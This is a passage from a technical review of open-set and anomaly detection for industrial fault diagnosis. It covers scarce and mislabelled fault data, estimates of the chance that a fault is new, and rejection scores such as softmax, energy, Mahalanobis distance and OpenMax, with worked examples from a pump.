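In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) measured the effect of scarcity with artificial data, for which they could calculate the best possible result. Healthy points formed three clusters, and faulty points came from about 200 small clusters arranged on a sphere. The points had two or ten features. The classes overlapped slightly, so even an ideal detector that raised false alarms on 1% of healthy points would miss 7.4% of faults with two features and 15% with ten.

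They trained 14 detectors on sets of 1,000 to 10,000 points. In the main experiment, 0.5% of the training points were faulty, compared with half of the roughly 41,000 test points. The table gives the range containing 95% of the AUROC results for three of the detectors, using ten features. The nearest-neighbour detector trains on healthy points only and scores a new point by its distance to the closest of them. The support vector machine draws a boundary between labelled healthy and faulty points, and XGBOD feeds the scores of several healthy-only detectors into a classifier trained on labels.

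| Faulty training points | Nearest neighbours | XGBOD | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.954–0.975 | 0.870–0.963 | 0.355–0.922 |
| 10 | 0.965–0.975 | 0.885–0.971 | 0.514–0.951 |
| 25 | 0.968–0.974 | 0.947–0.977 | 0.917–0.967 |
| 50 | 0.969–0.974 | 0.967–0.981 | 0.948–0.975 |

With five faulty examples, a classifier that relies on them can do worse than chance. Detectors trained only on healthy data performed better up to about 30 faulty examples, and methods that use labels overtook them between 30 and 50. When Wheat and colleagues varied the numbers of healthy and faulty points separately, adding healthy points rarely made a significant difference.

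The number of faults matters more than their percentage. Among the production datasets that Wheat and colleagues list, one from a Bosch production line has a fault rate of only 0.6%, but its nearly 1.2 million examples include about 7,000 faults. Another, from Bosch milling machines, has a fault rate of 4%, but its 851 examples include only about 34 faults.

Scarcity also makes it hard to tell which detector is best. Wheat and colleagues picked the detector with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data and checks on the remaining fifth, using a different fifth each time. With five faulty examples, each check contained one. In the two-feature problem, the 95% range for the chosen detector's test AUROC ran from 0.48 below its validation AUROC to 0.02 above it. With 50 faulty examples, the bottom of that range was about 0.04 below the validation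 AUROC.

The simulation does not test unknown faults in the strict sense, because training and test faults come from the same distribution. It comes close when examples are few, since five faulty points can represent at most five of the 200 clusters. But it does not show that a plant with 50 recorded bearing faults would do better to use a label-based method for cavitation. Wheat and colleagues warn that supervised methods may do poorly when test faults differ from those in training.

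### Four kinds of incomplete label

So far we have assumed that the labels are few but correct and complete. In maintenance records, they can be incomplete in four ways, each of which affects a rejection rule differently.

*A fault type may never have occurred.* This is the open-set problem. With no examples of the fault, engineers cannot test beforehand whether the rule will catch it.

*Windows labelled healthy may contain faults.* Suppose the pump cavitated on several nights before anyone noticed, and the log lists those nights as normal operation. The classifier learns to treat cavitation as healthy, so the rejection score for cavitation falls. The mislabelled windows can also raise the threshold. If engineers set it to reject 1% of 1,000 supposedly healthy windows, and the 20 highest scores belong to cavitation, the rule rejects ten cavitation windows and accepts the other ten. It also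 rejects no truly healthy window, which makes it look better than it is.

*Windows may have no label at all.* They do no harm if engineers leave them out of training, but they often make up most of the record, so engineers have good reason to use them. If a training method fills in the missing labels from the list of known classes, it will assign any unlabelled cavitation to one of those three classes, creating the same hidden faults as in the previous case.

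*Labels may be wrong.* If technicians logged a random 20% of bearing faults as misalignment, a network would minimise cross-entropy loss by giving every bearing-fault window a 0.8 probability of bearing fault. A rule with a threshold of 0.9 would then reject all of these windows. A network large enough to memorise the wrong labels might instead give misalignment a high probability in small regions among the bearing faults, and the rule would accept any unknown fault that fell there.

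### Faults hidden among healthy windows

*IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses faults hidden among training data labelled normal. The training set contains ten labelled anomalies per class and many windows labelled normal, 2% of which are actually anomalous. The detector should find both the labelled kinds of anomaly and new ones.

Their method looks for training windows that make the detector worse. It first trains a detector on all the data, then estimates how the loss on a validation set would change if a given training window counted slightly less. Retraining the network for every window would take far too long, so Zhou and colleagues use an approximation called an influence function:

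I(z_i) = −Σ_t ∇L(z_t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z_i)

The sum runs over the validation windows z_t. ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. A positive value means the detector would do better without window z_i. If that window is labeled "normal", the method relabels it "anomalous". With the simplified loss, relabeling reverses the sign of the window's gradient, so the estimated benefit is twice that of removing the window. The method also alters the features of some normal windows to create artificial anomalies.

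Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight datasets. Leaving the suspicious windows labelled "normal" lowered AUROC on all eight, by 0.012 to 0.115 and by 0.039 on average. The largest loss, from 0.829 to 0.714, was on recordings of epileptic seizures. Discarding the windows instead of relabelling them lowered AUROC by only 0.009 on average. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing hidden anomalies from the normal data, and a plant might gain much of it by dropping doubtful periods from the record. When they raised the contamination from 2% to 10%, the competing methods got steadily worse, while IMPACT stayed much more stable and improved on two of the datasets, probably because the relabelled windows gave it more anomalies to learn from.

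Labelled anomalies mostly helped the detector find more anomalies of the same kind. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues supplied labels for only one class of anomaly at a time. In a handwriting dataset where five letters counted as anomalies, the average AUROC was 0.99 for the labelled letter and 0.75 for the other four. For the seizures, it was 0.85 for the labelled class and 0.72 for the others. On two datasets, adding examples of the labelled class made the detector worse overall, which suggests that it became specialised to that class.

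None of this shows how well the method would work on industrial machines. Three of the datasets come from computer servers, and others contain handwriting, speech, heart signals and brain signals. The contamination was also fairly benign, since the hidden anomalies were a random sample from the test data. The validation set was a random fifth of the training windows. If a plant's log lists every cavitation window as healthy, a validation set drawn this way contains the same mistake. Training on the wrong labels would then appear to help, and the influence function would give no basis for flagging them.

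### Unlabelled windows and the use of test data

Semi-supervised methods train on labelled and unlabelled data together. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Set Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, point out that unknown classes in the unlabelled data can make diagnosis less accurate. They start with contrastive learning, which needs no labels. It typically trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same window and to keep the features of different windows apart. This may preserve details that aren't needed to distinguish the known classes, such as the irregularity of cavitation noise. They then jointly train two classifiers, one for the known classes and one for open-set recognition, on data from both known and unknown classes. They report state-of-the-art results on three bearing datasets, including with few labels.

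*Graph Neural Network-Based Semi-Supervised Open-Set Fault Diagnosis for Marine Machinery Systems* (Lou, Atoui and colleagues, 2025) uses the test set as the unlabelled data. Its data come from a simulator of a ship's propulsion system at nine speeds. The known classes are gradual decay of the propeller, the hull and the gas turbine's compressor, and the unknown fault is decay of the gas turbine.

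They first train a network on the known faults and use a statistical distance limit to find test samples that fit none of them. They keep such a sample only if about half of its six nearest neighbours also fit none, and label the kept samples "unknown". A second network with an extra output for "unknown" trains on the labelled data and these samples, and then classifies the whole test set, including the samples it trained on. Averaged over the nine speeds, the results were as follows:

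| Method | Unknown fault detected | Known faults classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a 0.9 threshold | 26% | 99% |
| UKFD, a form of discriminant analysis | 96% | 85% |
| OVRN-CD, a deep open-set method | 85% | 93% |
| Lou and colleagues' method | 98% | 99% |

The comparison favours the last row, because Lou and colleagues' second network has already trained on examples of the fault it has to detect, while the other methods set their thresholds from the labelled training data alone. These examples were also plentiful, since a quarter of the test samples at each speed came from the unknown fault. On a ship, the first few readings of a new fault might have too few neighbours from the same fault to pass the check. Once the second network has trained on gas turbine decay, its "unknown" output is largely a class for that fault, and it is unclear whether it would also catch another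 new one.

The distance limit becomes looser when training samples are scarce. It contains the factor d(n² − 1) / [n(n − d)], where d is the number of features and n is the number of training samples in the class. With ten features and the 1,260 samples per class in this experiment, the factor is about 10. With 12 samples it would be about 60, so the region that counts as a rare fault would be much larger and could include unknown faults. With ten samples or fewer, the limit is undefined.

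*Your Data Is Not Perfect* (Fang, Easwaran and colleagues, 2024) also trains on the unlabelled data it tests on, in this case images. The labelled and unlabelled images differ in style, as cartoons and photographs do, and can also differ in class frequencies. The method gives each image its own rejection threshold, because unknown images that resemble a known class need a different threshold from those that resemble none. It also groups similar unlabelled images so that rare classes are not lost among common ones. In one comparison on DomainNet, a large image collection, it beat every competing method by 9.06%. The shift in class frequencies is the realistic part for a plant, since a fault that was rare in last year's records can be common this year.

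Training on unlabelled test data is legitimate if the aim is to sort a finished recording, for example after a voyage. However, it does not show how well a monitor will recognise a new fault when it first appears. Zhao and colleagues' procedure had the same problem. A better test would put some recordings of an unknown fault in the unlabelled pool, then score the method on separate recordings of that fault and on a second unknown fault that is not in the pool.

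### The chance that the next fault is new

A plant's fault log can also help estimate how often unknown faults will turn up. The classical tool is the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they observe belongs to a new species. If M₁ fault types appear exactly once among n records, the estimated probability that the next record shows a new type is M₁/n.

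The reason is that when one record is taken out of the log, its type is missing from the remaining records only if that type occurs once. If the pump's owner has 100 fault records and five types occur once each, then five of the records have a type not found in the others. The estimated chance that the next fault is of a new type is therefore 5/100, or 5%.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, turn this estimate into a p-value for the hypothesis that the next fault is new. For the example it is

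(M₁ + 1) / (n + 1) = 6/101 ≈ 0.059

The extra 1 in each place stands for the next fault. If that fault is new, the log will hold 101 records and six types that occur once. If the records are also exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 101 is equally probable, the chance that one of these six comes last is 6/101. A plant that rules out "new" whenever the p-value is at most 0.05 will therefore wrongly rule out a new fault in at most 5% of all cases. Here the p-value is 0.059, so the plant can't rule out "new". With three types seen once, the p-value would be 4/101, or 0.040, and the plant could rule it out.

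This version ignores the sensor signals, but Xie and colleagues also give a version that compares the new fault's features with those of the five types seen once. The p-value falls to 1/101 if the new fault looks more like the common types than any of the five do, and stays at 6/101 if it looks less like them than any of the five do.

They use the p-value to repair conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible classes instead of a single one. The set should contain the true class with a chosen probability 1 − α, such as 90%. The standard method first measures how badly each candidate class fits the new input. It keeps the class if the misfit is not unusually large compared with that of earlier labelled examples. This ordinarily guarantees the 90%, but a set made up of known classes can never contain a new fault. Xie and colleagues prove that the probability of including the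 true class, called the coverage, then satisfies

1 − α − P(new) ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + min{1/(n + 1), α − P(new)}

New faults can thus lower coverage by at most P(new). With α = 0.1 and a 5% chance of a new fault, coverage lies between 85% and about 91%. With a 20% chance, it lies between 70% and 80%, so it cannot reach the promised 90%.

Their method restores the guarantee by adding a "joker", a symbol for all unseen classes, unless the p-value is low enough to rule out a new class. They tested it on photographs of celebrities, where each person was a class and many people in the test set were new. It reached the intended 80% coverage at every sample size, while the standard method fell short on small samples. To handle class imbalance, an adapted version assigns people with only one photograph to the training data, so that the classifier can learn from them, and corrects the later calculations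 for this choice.

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it does not ensure coverage of rare but serious faults. In simulations where new classes were very rare, the method always left the joker out and so never covered a new class, yet its overall coverage was still correct. A plant could easily cause this by counting windows instead of failures. One bearing failure may produce 500 windows, so after a few failures no type occurs only once, and the p-value is close to zero. Each record should be a separate failure. The result also depends on how finely technicians classify failures. If they split "bearing fault" into several kinds of damage, more types will occur only once, and a misspelt name in the log adds a type that does not exist.

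Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet for a machine that ages. It requires that the faults in a pump's first year could just as well have occurred in its twentieth, but seals harden, metal corrodes, and some faults take years to develop. A log from the first ten years may contain no fault type that occurs only once, which gives an estimate of zero just before corrosion faults begin. Repairs and design changes also alter the mix of faults. Xie and colleagues list such shifts as future work, since classes that are rare or absent in the old data may become common later.

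Exchangeability is more plausible for a fleet of similar pumps of mixed ages, if the mix stays roughly constant. A plant can also check for it by splitting its log by date. Suppose the first 100 records give an estimate of 5% for the chance that the next record is a new fault type. If exchangeability holds, the next 20 records should contain about one new type on average, or slightly fewer as the list of known types grows. If they contain six, the old records are a poor guide to the machine's current faults.

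## Scoring a window against the known faults

The easiest way to let a trained classifier label a window "unknown" is to compute a rejection score from the logits or features it already produces. This requires no retraining, and engineers can change the score without changing the classifier. But no score can recover information the network has discarded, so the choice of score matters only when the logits or features retain some information about the new fault.

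### Scores from the softmax

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability* with its sign reversed, so that a higher score means a less familiar window:

s(x) = −max_c p_c

With a threshold of −0.9, the pump's classifier accepts a healthy window with a top probability of 0.97 and rejects the cavitation window with 0.89. It also rejects every real bearing fault that it classifies correctly with a top probability below 0.9.

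Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on images, text and speech. They found that it can rank inputs well even when the probabilities are misleading. Their digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, yet the AUROC was 0.90 because real digits usually received higher confidence.

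The ranking gets worse as the unknowns become more similar to the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in newspaper text. The score separated newspaper text from tweets with an AUROC of 0.80, but the AUROC fell to 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to news. The network's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%. Even so, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls the score a general-purpose baseline that is not easy to beat, and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses it as one of three baselines for finding new faults in images.

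Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to widen the gap between known and unknown inputs with a method called ODIN. It starts with temperature scaling, dividing the logits by a large T such as 1,000 to get probabilities p_c(x; T). The top class stays the same, but the scaling can change which of two windows looks more familiar. At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up. At a very large T, it depends on the sum of the gaps to all the other logits:

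max_c p_c(x; T) ≈ 1/K + (1/(K²T)) Σ_j (o_max − o_j)

Suppose a real bearing fault gets logits of 10 for bearing fault, 5 for misaligned shaft and −5 for healthy, because the two faults have something in common and neither looks healthy. An unknown fault gets 10, 4 and 4. At T = 1 the unknown fault looks slightly more familiar, scoring 0.995 against 0.993. At T = 1,000 the order reverses, and the unknown fault scores 0.3347 against 0.3356. Liang and colleagues saw this pattern in photographs. For a dog, the network's output for "cat" was close to its output for "dog", and its outputs for vehicles were far lower. An unknown image could also have one large output, but its other outputs were close together. With only two known classes, the score depends only on the gap between their logits, so the temperature cannot change the ranking.

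ODIN also moves the input a small step ε in the direction that raises the network's confidence:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_c p_c(x; T))

A step of size ε raises the logarithm of the top probability by roughly ε times the summed absolute gradient, which tends to be larger for known inputs. If two windows both have a top probability of 0.90, with gradient sums of 50 and 10, a step of 0.001 raises their top probabilities to about 0.946 and 0.909, so a threshold can now separate them. Since every reading moves by the same amount, the step only makes sense for sensors on comparable scales.

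At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the plain softmax score accepted 34.7% of the unknown images from TinyImageNet, while ODIN accepted 4.3%. The advantage nearly vanished when Liang and colleagues trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as unknowns. ODIN raised AUROC only from 0.766 to 0.778 and still accepted 81% of the unknown images. Detecting a new pump fault is probably more like this second test. On bearing data, Song and colleagues found that ODIN performed much worse than the plain softmax score.

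Tuning is another obstacle, because a plant may have no recordings of unknown faults to tune on. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unknown dataset, then tested on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little, but their procedure still needs some unknown data. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that this procedure gives a separate ε for each unknown dataset, and replaces it with a search that needs only known data.

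### What the softmax discards

Even with a temperature, the softmax ignores the overall level of the logits. A window with logits of 12, 4 and 3 and another with 6, −2 and −3 both get a top probability of 0.9995, although the network produced twice as large an output for the first. The *maximum logit* keeps this information:

s(x) = −max_c o_c

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends this score because the softmax normalises away much of the difference in feature length between known and unknown images. This difference is the familiarity signal that Dietterich and Guyer described.

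*Energy* also works on the raw logits but combines all of them:

E(x) = −T log Σ_c exp(o_c/T)

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show how it relates to the softmax. At T = 1,

log max_c p_c = E(x) + max_c o_c

The log of the top softmax probability is the sum of the energy and the maximum logit. Known inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so much of the useful signal cancels in the sum. In one example, a known photograph and an unknown house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but negated energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

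Three sets of logits bring out the differences. In every column a larger number means more familiar:

| Logits | Top probability, T = 1 | Top probability, T = 1,000 | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 4, 3 | 0.9995 | 0.3352 | 12 | 12.0005 |
| 6, −2, −3 | 0.9995 | 0.3352 | 6 | 6.0005 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 6 | 7.10 |

The last row shows a weakness of the energy score. A window that fits all three classes equally well counts as more familiar than one that clearly fits a single class. The effect is limited because negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, or 1.10 for three classes.

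On six sets of unknown images, energy reduced the average share of unknowns accepted from 51% to 33%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six sets, including a drop from 0.885 to 0.852 on texture images.

Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the density of the data, so that rare inputs get high energy, because training lowers the energy of the training examples, chiefly by raising the logit of the correct class. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit of a network leaves its probabilities and cross-entropy loss unchanged but shifts the energy of each window x by −g(x). Two networks that give identical probabilities for every window can therefore rank the windows by energy in completely different orders.

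Both logit scores also use one threshold for all classes, although typical logits can differ between classes. In the two-feature pump network, a threshold low enough to accept healthy windows also accepts an unknown fault with a bearing logit of 4, although a typical bearing fault has a bearing logit of 6.

*TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes get systematically larger logits on known data even when the evidence for a particular input is no stronger. The bonus of log 99 that "healthy" gains from class imbalance is one plausible source of such an offset. The subtraction would not fix the two-feature network, though. Its healthy logit is 3 for every window, so subtracting the average makes it 0 for every window, and healthy windows still look less familiar than faulty ones.

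### Distances between features

Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so a change in the features that the weights ignore never reaches the logits. A distance measured in the feature space can still pick it up. The *Mahalanobis distance* from a window with features z to class c is

M_c(x) = √[(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)]

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of the class and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes. The rejection score is the distance to the nearest class. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where known windows vary little.

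If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and the class mean is (0, 0), the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(4/4) = 1 and √(4/0.25) = 4. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is typical of the class, while the second is four standard deviations away and probably something new.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) moves the input slightly towards the nearest class, then computes the square of this distance at every layer of the network and takes a weighted sum. *Igeood* (2022) explains that the weights come from a logistic regression trained on both known and unknown examples. A plant without unknown examples can use the last layer alone, which needs no weights.

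When training data are scarce, the covariance matrix often has no inverse. *Igeood* describes the usual workaround, a pseudo-inverse, which gives zero weight to any direction in which the training windows did not vary. If the variances above were 4 and 0, the point (0, 2) would have a distance of 0, although no known window ever moved that way. With 512 features and 300 training windows from three classes, at least 215 directions would get zero weight. Adding a small constant to every variance fixes the example, where a constant of 0.01 raises the distance to about 20.

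Sharing one covariance matrix distorts the distances when the classes differ in spread. Suppose a feature has a variance of 1 for healthy windows and 9 for bearing faults, with 99 healthy windows for each faulty one. The pooled variance is 1.08. A bearing-fault window two of its class's standard deviations from the class mean then has a distance of 5.8, and the classifier would probably reject it as unknown.

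The method also assumes that each class forms a single cluster. In a simulated chemical process, Li and colleagues show a fault whose windows form two clusters, one for each operating mode. The mean of such a fault lies between the clusters, where there may be no known windows, so an unknown fault that lands there looks typical of the known one. Li and colleagues split each class into clusters with the K-means++ algorithm and measure the distance to the cluster's centre instead of the class mean.

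*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the Mahalanobis score that ignored class labels and used one overall mean and covariance detected unknown images about as well as the original. This suggests that the score does not work by checking whether a window fits its predicted class. It seems to add information that classification confidence lacks, and combining it with ODIN improved detection further.

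*Simplified Hopfield energy* is a cheaper comparison with the class mean. It takes the name from Hopfield networks, an early model of associative memory that stores patterns and retrieves the closest one. Song and colleagues compute the dot product of a window's features with the mean features of its predicted class ŷ, and reject the window if the result is too low. As a rejection score,

s(x) = −z · μ_ŷ

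A dot product depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. In the two-feature pump network, the mean of the bearing faults is (4, 0.5), and a typical bearing fault scores 16.25. An unknown fault with features (8, 4), which the network also calls a bearing fault, lies 5.3 units from that mean but scores 34, so it scores as more familiar than a real bearing fault. Typical healthy windows, at (0.5, 0.5), score only 0.5, so a single threshold low enough to accept them would also accept nearly anything the network calls a bearing fault. Scaling all feature vectors to the same length would remove both problems, but it would also remove any information in the length. Song and colleagues pair the score with contrastive training, which changes the features.

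Li and colleagues list virtual-logit matching (ViM) among the scores that computer vision offers for finding unknown classes. It combines features and logits. The training features usually vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and ViM measures the length of the part of a new feature vector that lies outside them, the residual r(x). It turns this length into an extra logit and calculates a softmax over all the logits:

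o₀ = a‖r(x)‖, s(x) = exp(o₀) / [exp(o₀) + Σ_c exp(o_c)]

The factor a is the average maximum logit of the training windows divided by their average residual, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. If these averages are 5 and 0.5, a is 10. A cavitation window might have the logits of a typical bearing fault (6, 3 and 0.75) but a residual of 0.8, because a trace of its irregular noise survived in the features. Its extra logit is then 10 × 0.8 = 8, and its score is 0.88. A real bearing fault with the same logits and a residual of 0.4 scores 0.11.

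ViM fails when a new fault stays within the main directions of the training data, since its residual is then small. It can also raise false alarms for rare known faults. If nearly all training windows are healthy, the main directions describe healthy variation, so a known bearing fault may have a large residual.

### OpenMax and the largest distances

A distance of 4 may be normal for a fault that varies a lot and extreme for one that hardly varies. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, developed for images, converts distances into rejection probabilities separately for each class. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest or smallest values in a sample behave. The procedure for a pump would be:

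1. Run the training windows through the network, keep those it classifies correctly, and average their logits to get a mean vector for each class.
2. Measure the distance from each of these windows to its class mean.
3. Take the η largest distances in each class (the tail) and fit a Weibull distribution to them.
4. For a new window, measure the distances to the means of the α classes with the largest logits, and use the fitted distributions to obtain a rejection probability for each.
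5. Reduce these logits according to their rejection probabilities, and give the amount removed to a new logit for "unknown".
6. Apply the softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Report "unknown" if that class wins or if the highest probability is below a second threshold.

The Weibull distribution has a location τ, a scale λ and a shape κ. The rejection probability at distance d is

F(d) = 1 − exp(−[(d − τ)/λ]^κ) for d > τ, and 0 otherwise

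With a location of 2, a scale of 1 and a shape of 2, a distance of 3 gives 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.63 and a distance of 4 gives 1 − e⁻⁴ = 0.98. For the class with the i-th largest logit, step 5 multiplies the logit by

ω_i = 1 − [(α − i)/α] F(d_i)

(The formula in the published algorithm has 1 − F in place of F, but the accompanying text describes a scaled F.)

Suppose a window gets logits of 6 for bearing fault, 3 for healthy and 0.75 for misaligned shaft. It lies 4 units from the bearing-fault mean and 5 from the healthy mean, both classes have the Weibull distribution above, and α is 3. The bearing-fault logit falls from 6 to 2.07 and the healthy logit from 3 to 2.00. The third logit stays at 0.75 because its weight is always 1. The "unknown" logit is the sum of the two reductions, 3.93 + 1.00 = 4.93, and the softmax gives it a probability of 0.89. Without OpenMax, the softmax would give bearing fault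 a probability of 0.95.

Bendale and Boult prove that the method limits open space risk, since a window far from every class mean gets a high rejection probability. The proof uses distance between logit vectors, so it does not cover a strange signal that the network maps close to a known mean. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax will probably miss unknown classes that are fine-grained variants of known ones. Step 6 includes a second threshold partly because such inputs sometimes have a familiar pattern of logits at a low overall level.

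"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from unknown classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns designed to get high-confidence predictions. OpenMax handled 4.3% more of the images correctly than a softmax with the best threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images, which have no obvious counterpart in industrial sensor data, so the overall gain may overstate how much OpenMax would help with new faults.

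The tail fit is unreliable when a fault has few examples. Bendale and Boult chose a tail of 20 distances for classes with roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images each, so the tail was about the most distant 2%. For a bearing fault with 25 windows, a tail of 20 is most of the class. If the curve fits well, about half of those 20 windows get a rejection probability above 0.5, which is 40% of the class. Using only the most distant 2% isn't possible either, because that is less than one window, too few to estimate three parameters.

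A fit to a small tail is also sensitive to single windows. If one mislabelled window stretched the scale from 1 to 2, the rejection probability at a distance of 4 would fall from 0.98 to 0.63. Cutting the record into more windows helps little when they all come from the same worn bearing. Li and colleagues fit Weibull distributions to distances from cluster centres. This suits faults with several clusters, but splitting a class leaves fewer windows for each fit.

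Even with plenty of data, the tail size needs tuning. Bendale and Boult found that larger tails rejected more unknown images but also more known ones, and they recommend tuning with a sample of unknowns. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, 2024) used a version of OpenMax that measures distances between features. Their best tail sizes ranged from 250 to 1,000, and they concluded that every new dataset or application needs its own tuning. A tail of 1,000 can include most of an ImageNet class, so the fitted curve describes ordinary members as well as extreme ones.

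### Elaborate scores and good classifiers

Vaze and colleagues questioned whether the field needed these elaborate methods. They trained three open-set methods on small image benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for the unknown ones.

Part of this figure may come from mixing datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and to tell from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects, so the two measures would rise together across datasets even if better training did not improve the detection of unknown classes. The tests on ImageNet avoid this problem because the known classes stay the same. Across different network architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 and 1.00, respectively.

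Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and softened labels. The table gives the resulting AUROC on three of their six benchmarks. The last column shows results for ARPL + CS, a leading method of the time that learns reference points for "not this class" and trains on artificial unknowns.

| Images | Softmax, original training | Softmax, better training | Maximum logit, better training | ARPL + CS, better training |
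|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.825 |

Most of the improvement came from training the classifier better, and only a little from changing the score. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the maximum logit and ARPL + CS differed by 0.03 percentage points. Earlier papers often left out the accuracy on known classes, so readers could not tell how much of a reported gain came from a better classifier.

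AUROC depended far more on the unknown classes' similarity to the known ones than on their number. On ImageNet, replacing dissimilar unknown classes with similar ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, whereas going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by about 0.6 points. This is a practical argument against Scheirer and colleagues' measure of openness, which depends only on the number of classes.

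Vaze and colleagues suggest that the correlation arises because more accurate networks are better calibrated, which makes low confidence a better sign of a new class. But calibration on the known classes doesn't guarantee anything about faults outside them. The electronic nose for plant diseases is a counterexample, since it easily told the known diseases apart but did worse than chance on two new ones. Accuracy is also a poor guide for choosing between fault classifiers that all score close to 100% on the known faults.

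Later work complicates the case for the maximum logit. Bisgin and colleagues compared five scoring methods on ImageNet, using networks from three kinds of training. The maximum logit had the highest AUROC in all three of their test settings, but they call the conclusion that it is the best method misleading. They prefer a joint measure, which counts a known image only if the method both accepts it and classifies it correctly. For ordinarily trained networks, the results were as follows:

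| Unknown classes | Score | AUROC | Known correct, 1% of unknowns accepted | Known correct, 10% of unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | Maximum softmax | 0.88 | 32% | 55% |
| Very different | Maximum logit | 0.97 | 50% | 66% |
| Very different | OpenMax | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |
| Similar | Maximum softmax | 0.80 | Out of reach | 54% |
| Similar | Maximum logit | 0.84 | 21% | 52% |
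| Similar | OpenMax | 0.81 | Out of reach | 55% |

In the easy test, the known classes were breeds of dog and the unknown ones included vehicles and food. OpenMax beat the maximum logit at the strict threshold despite its lower AUROC. In the hard test, the maximum logit had the highest AUROC but the lowest share of correct answers when 10% of unknowns were accepted. It did have one clear advantage over the softmax probability, which was practically 1 for so many unknown images that no threshold could bring their acceptance down to 1%, while their raw logits still differed. Bisgin and colleagues concluded that no method offered a reasonable improvement over the plain softmax score when known and unknown classes were similar. They also tuned OpenMax on images from additional classes outside the known list, which a plant would not have.

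Sensor signals may behave differently from photographs. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, from November 2026, provides a comparison on multichannel time series, though they come from brains rather than machines. It uses 11,296 windows of 15 seconds from 206 people. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained network on three common seizure types at a time, holding out a fourth, and repeated everything with three random divisions of the patients. They tested seven scores on four rare seizure types and on the held-out common type:

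| Score | AUROC, rare types | AUROC, held-out common type |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.662 | 0.544 |
| Energy | 0.642 | 0.583 |
| Distance to nearest training windows | 0.634 | 0.561 |
| Maximum logit | 0.626 | 0.581 |
| COSTARR | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| GHOST | 0.594 | 0.575 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.551 | 0.568 |

GHOST combines a Gaussian model of each class's features with normalised logits. COSTARR combines the features, the same features multiplied by the weights of the predicted class, and that class's logit. Neither of these recent methods beat energy on the rare types. The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on the rare types and last on the held-out type, and the gaps between the leading scores were about as large as the variation between repetitions. The benchmark therefore does not reliably rank the leading scores, although the plain softmax score was clearly weak on the rare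 types.

The classifier was mediocre, with 55% to 74% accuracy on the known types. That fits Vaze and colleagues' view that a poor classifier makes a poor detector of unknowns, but one network on one dataset can't confirm it. Some seizure types are also hard to separate by definition, because doctors use two of the four common labels when a recording shows no signs of a more specific type. The label "healthy" may cause a similar problem for pumps.

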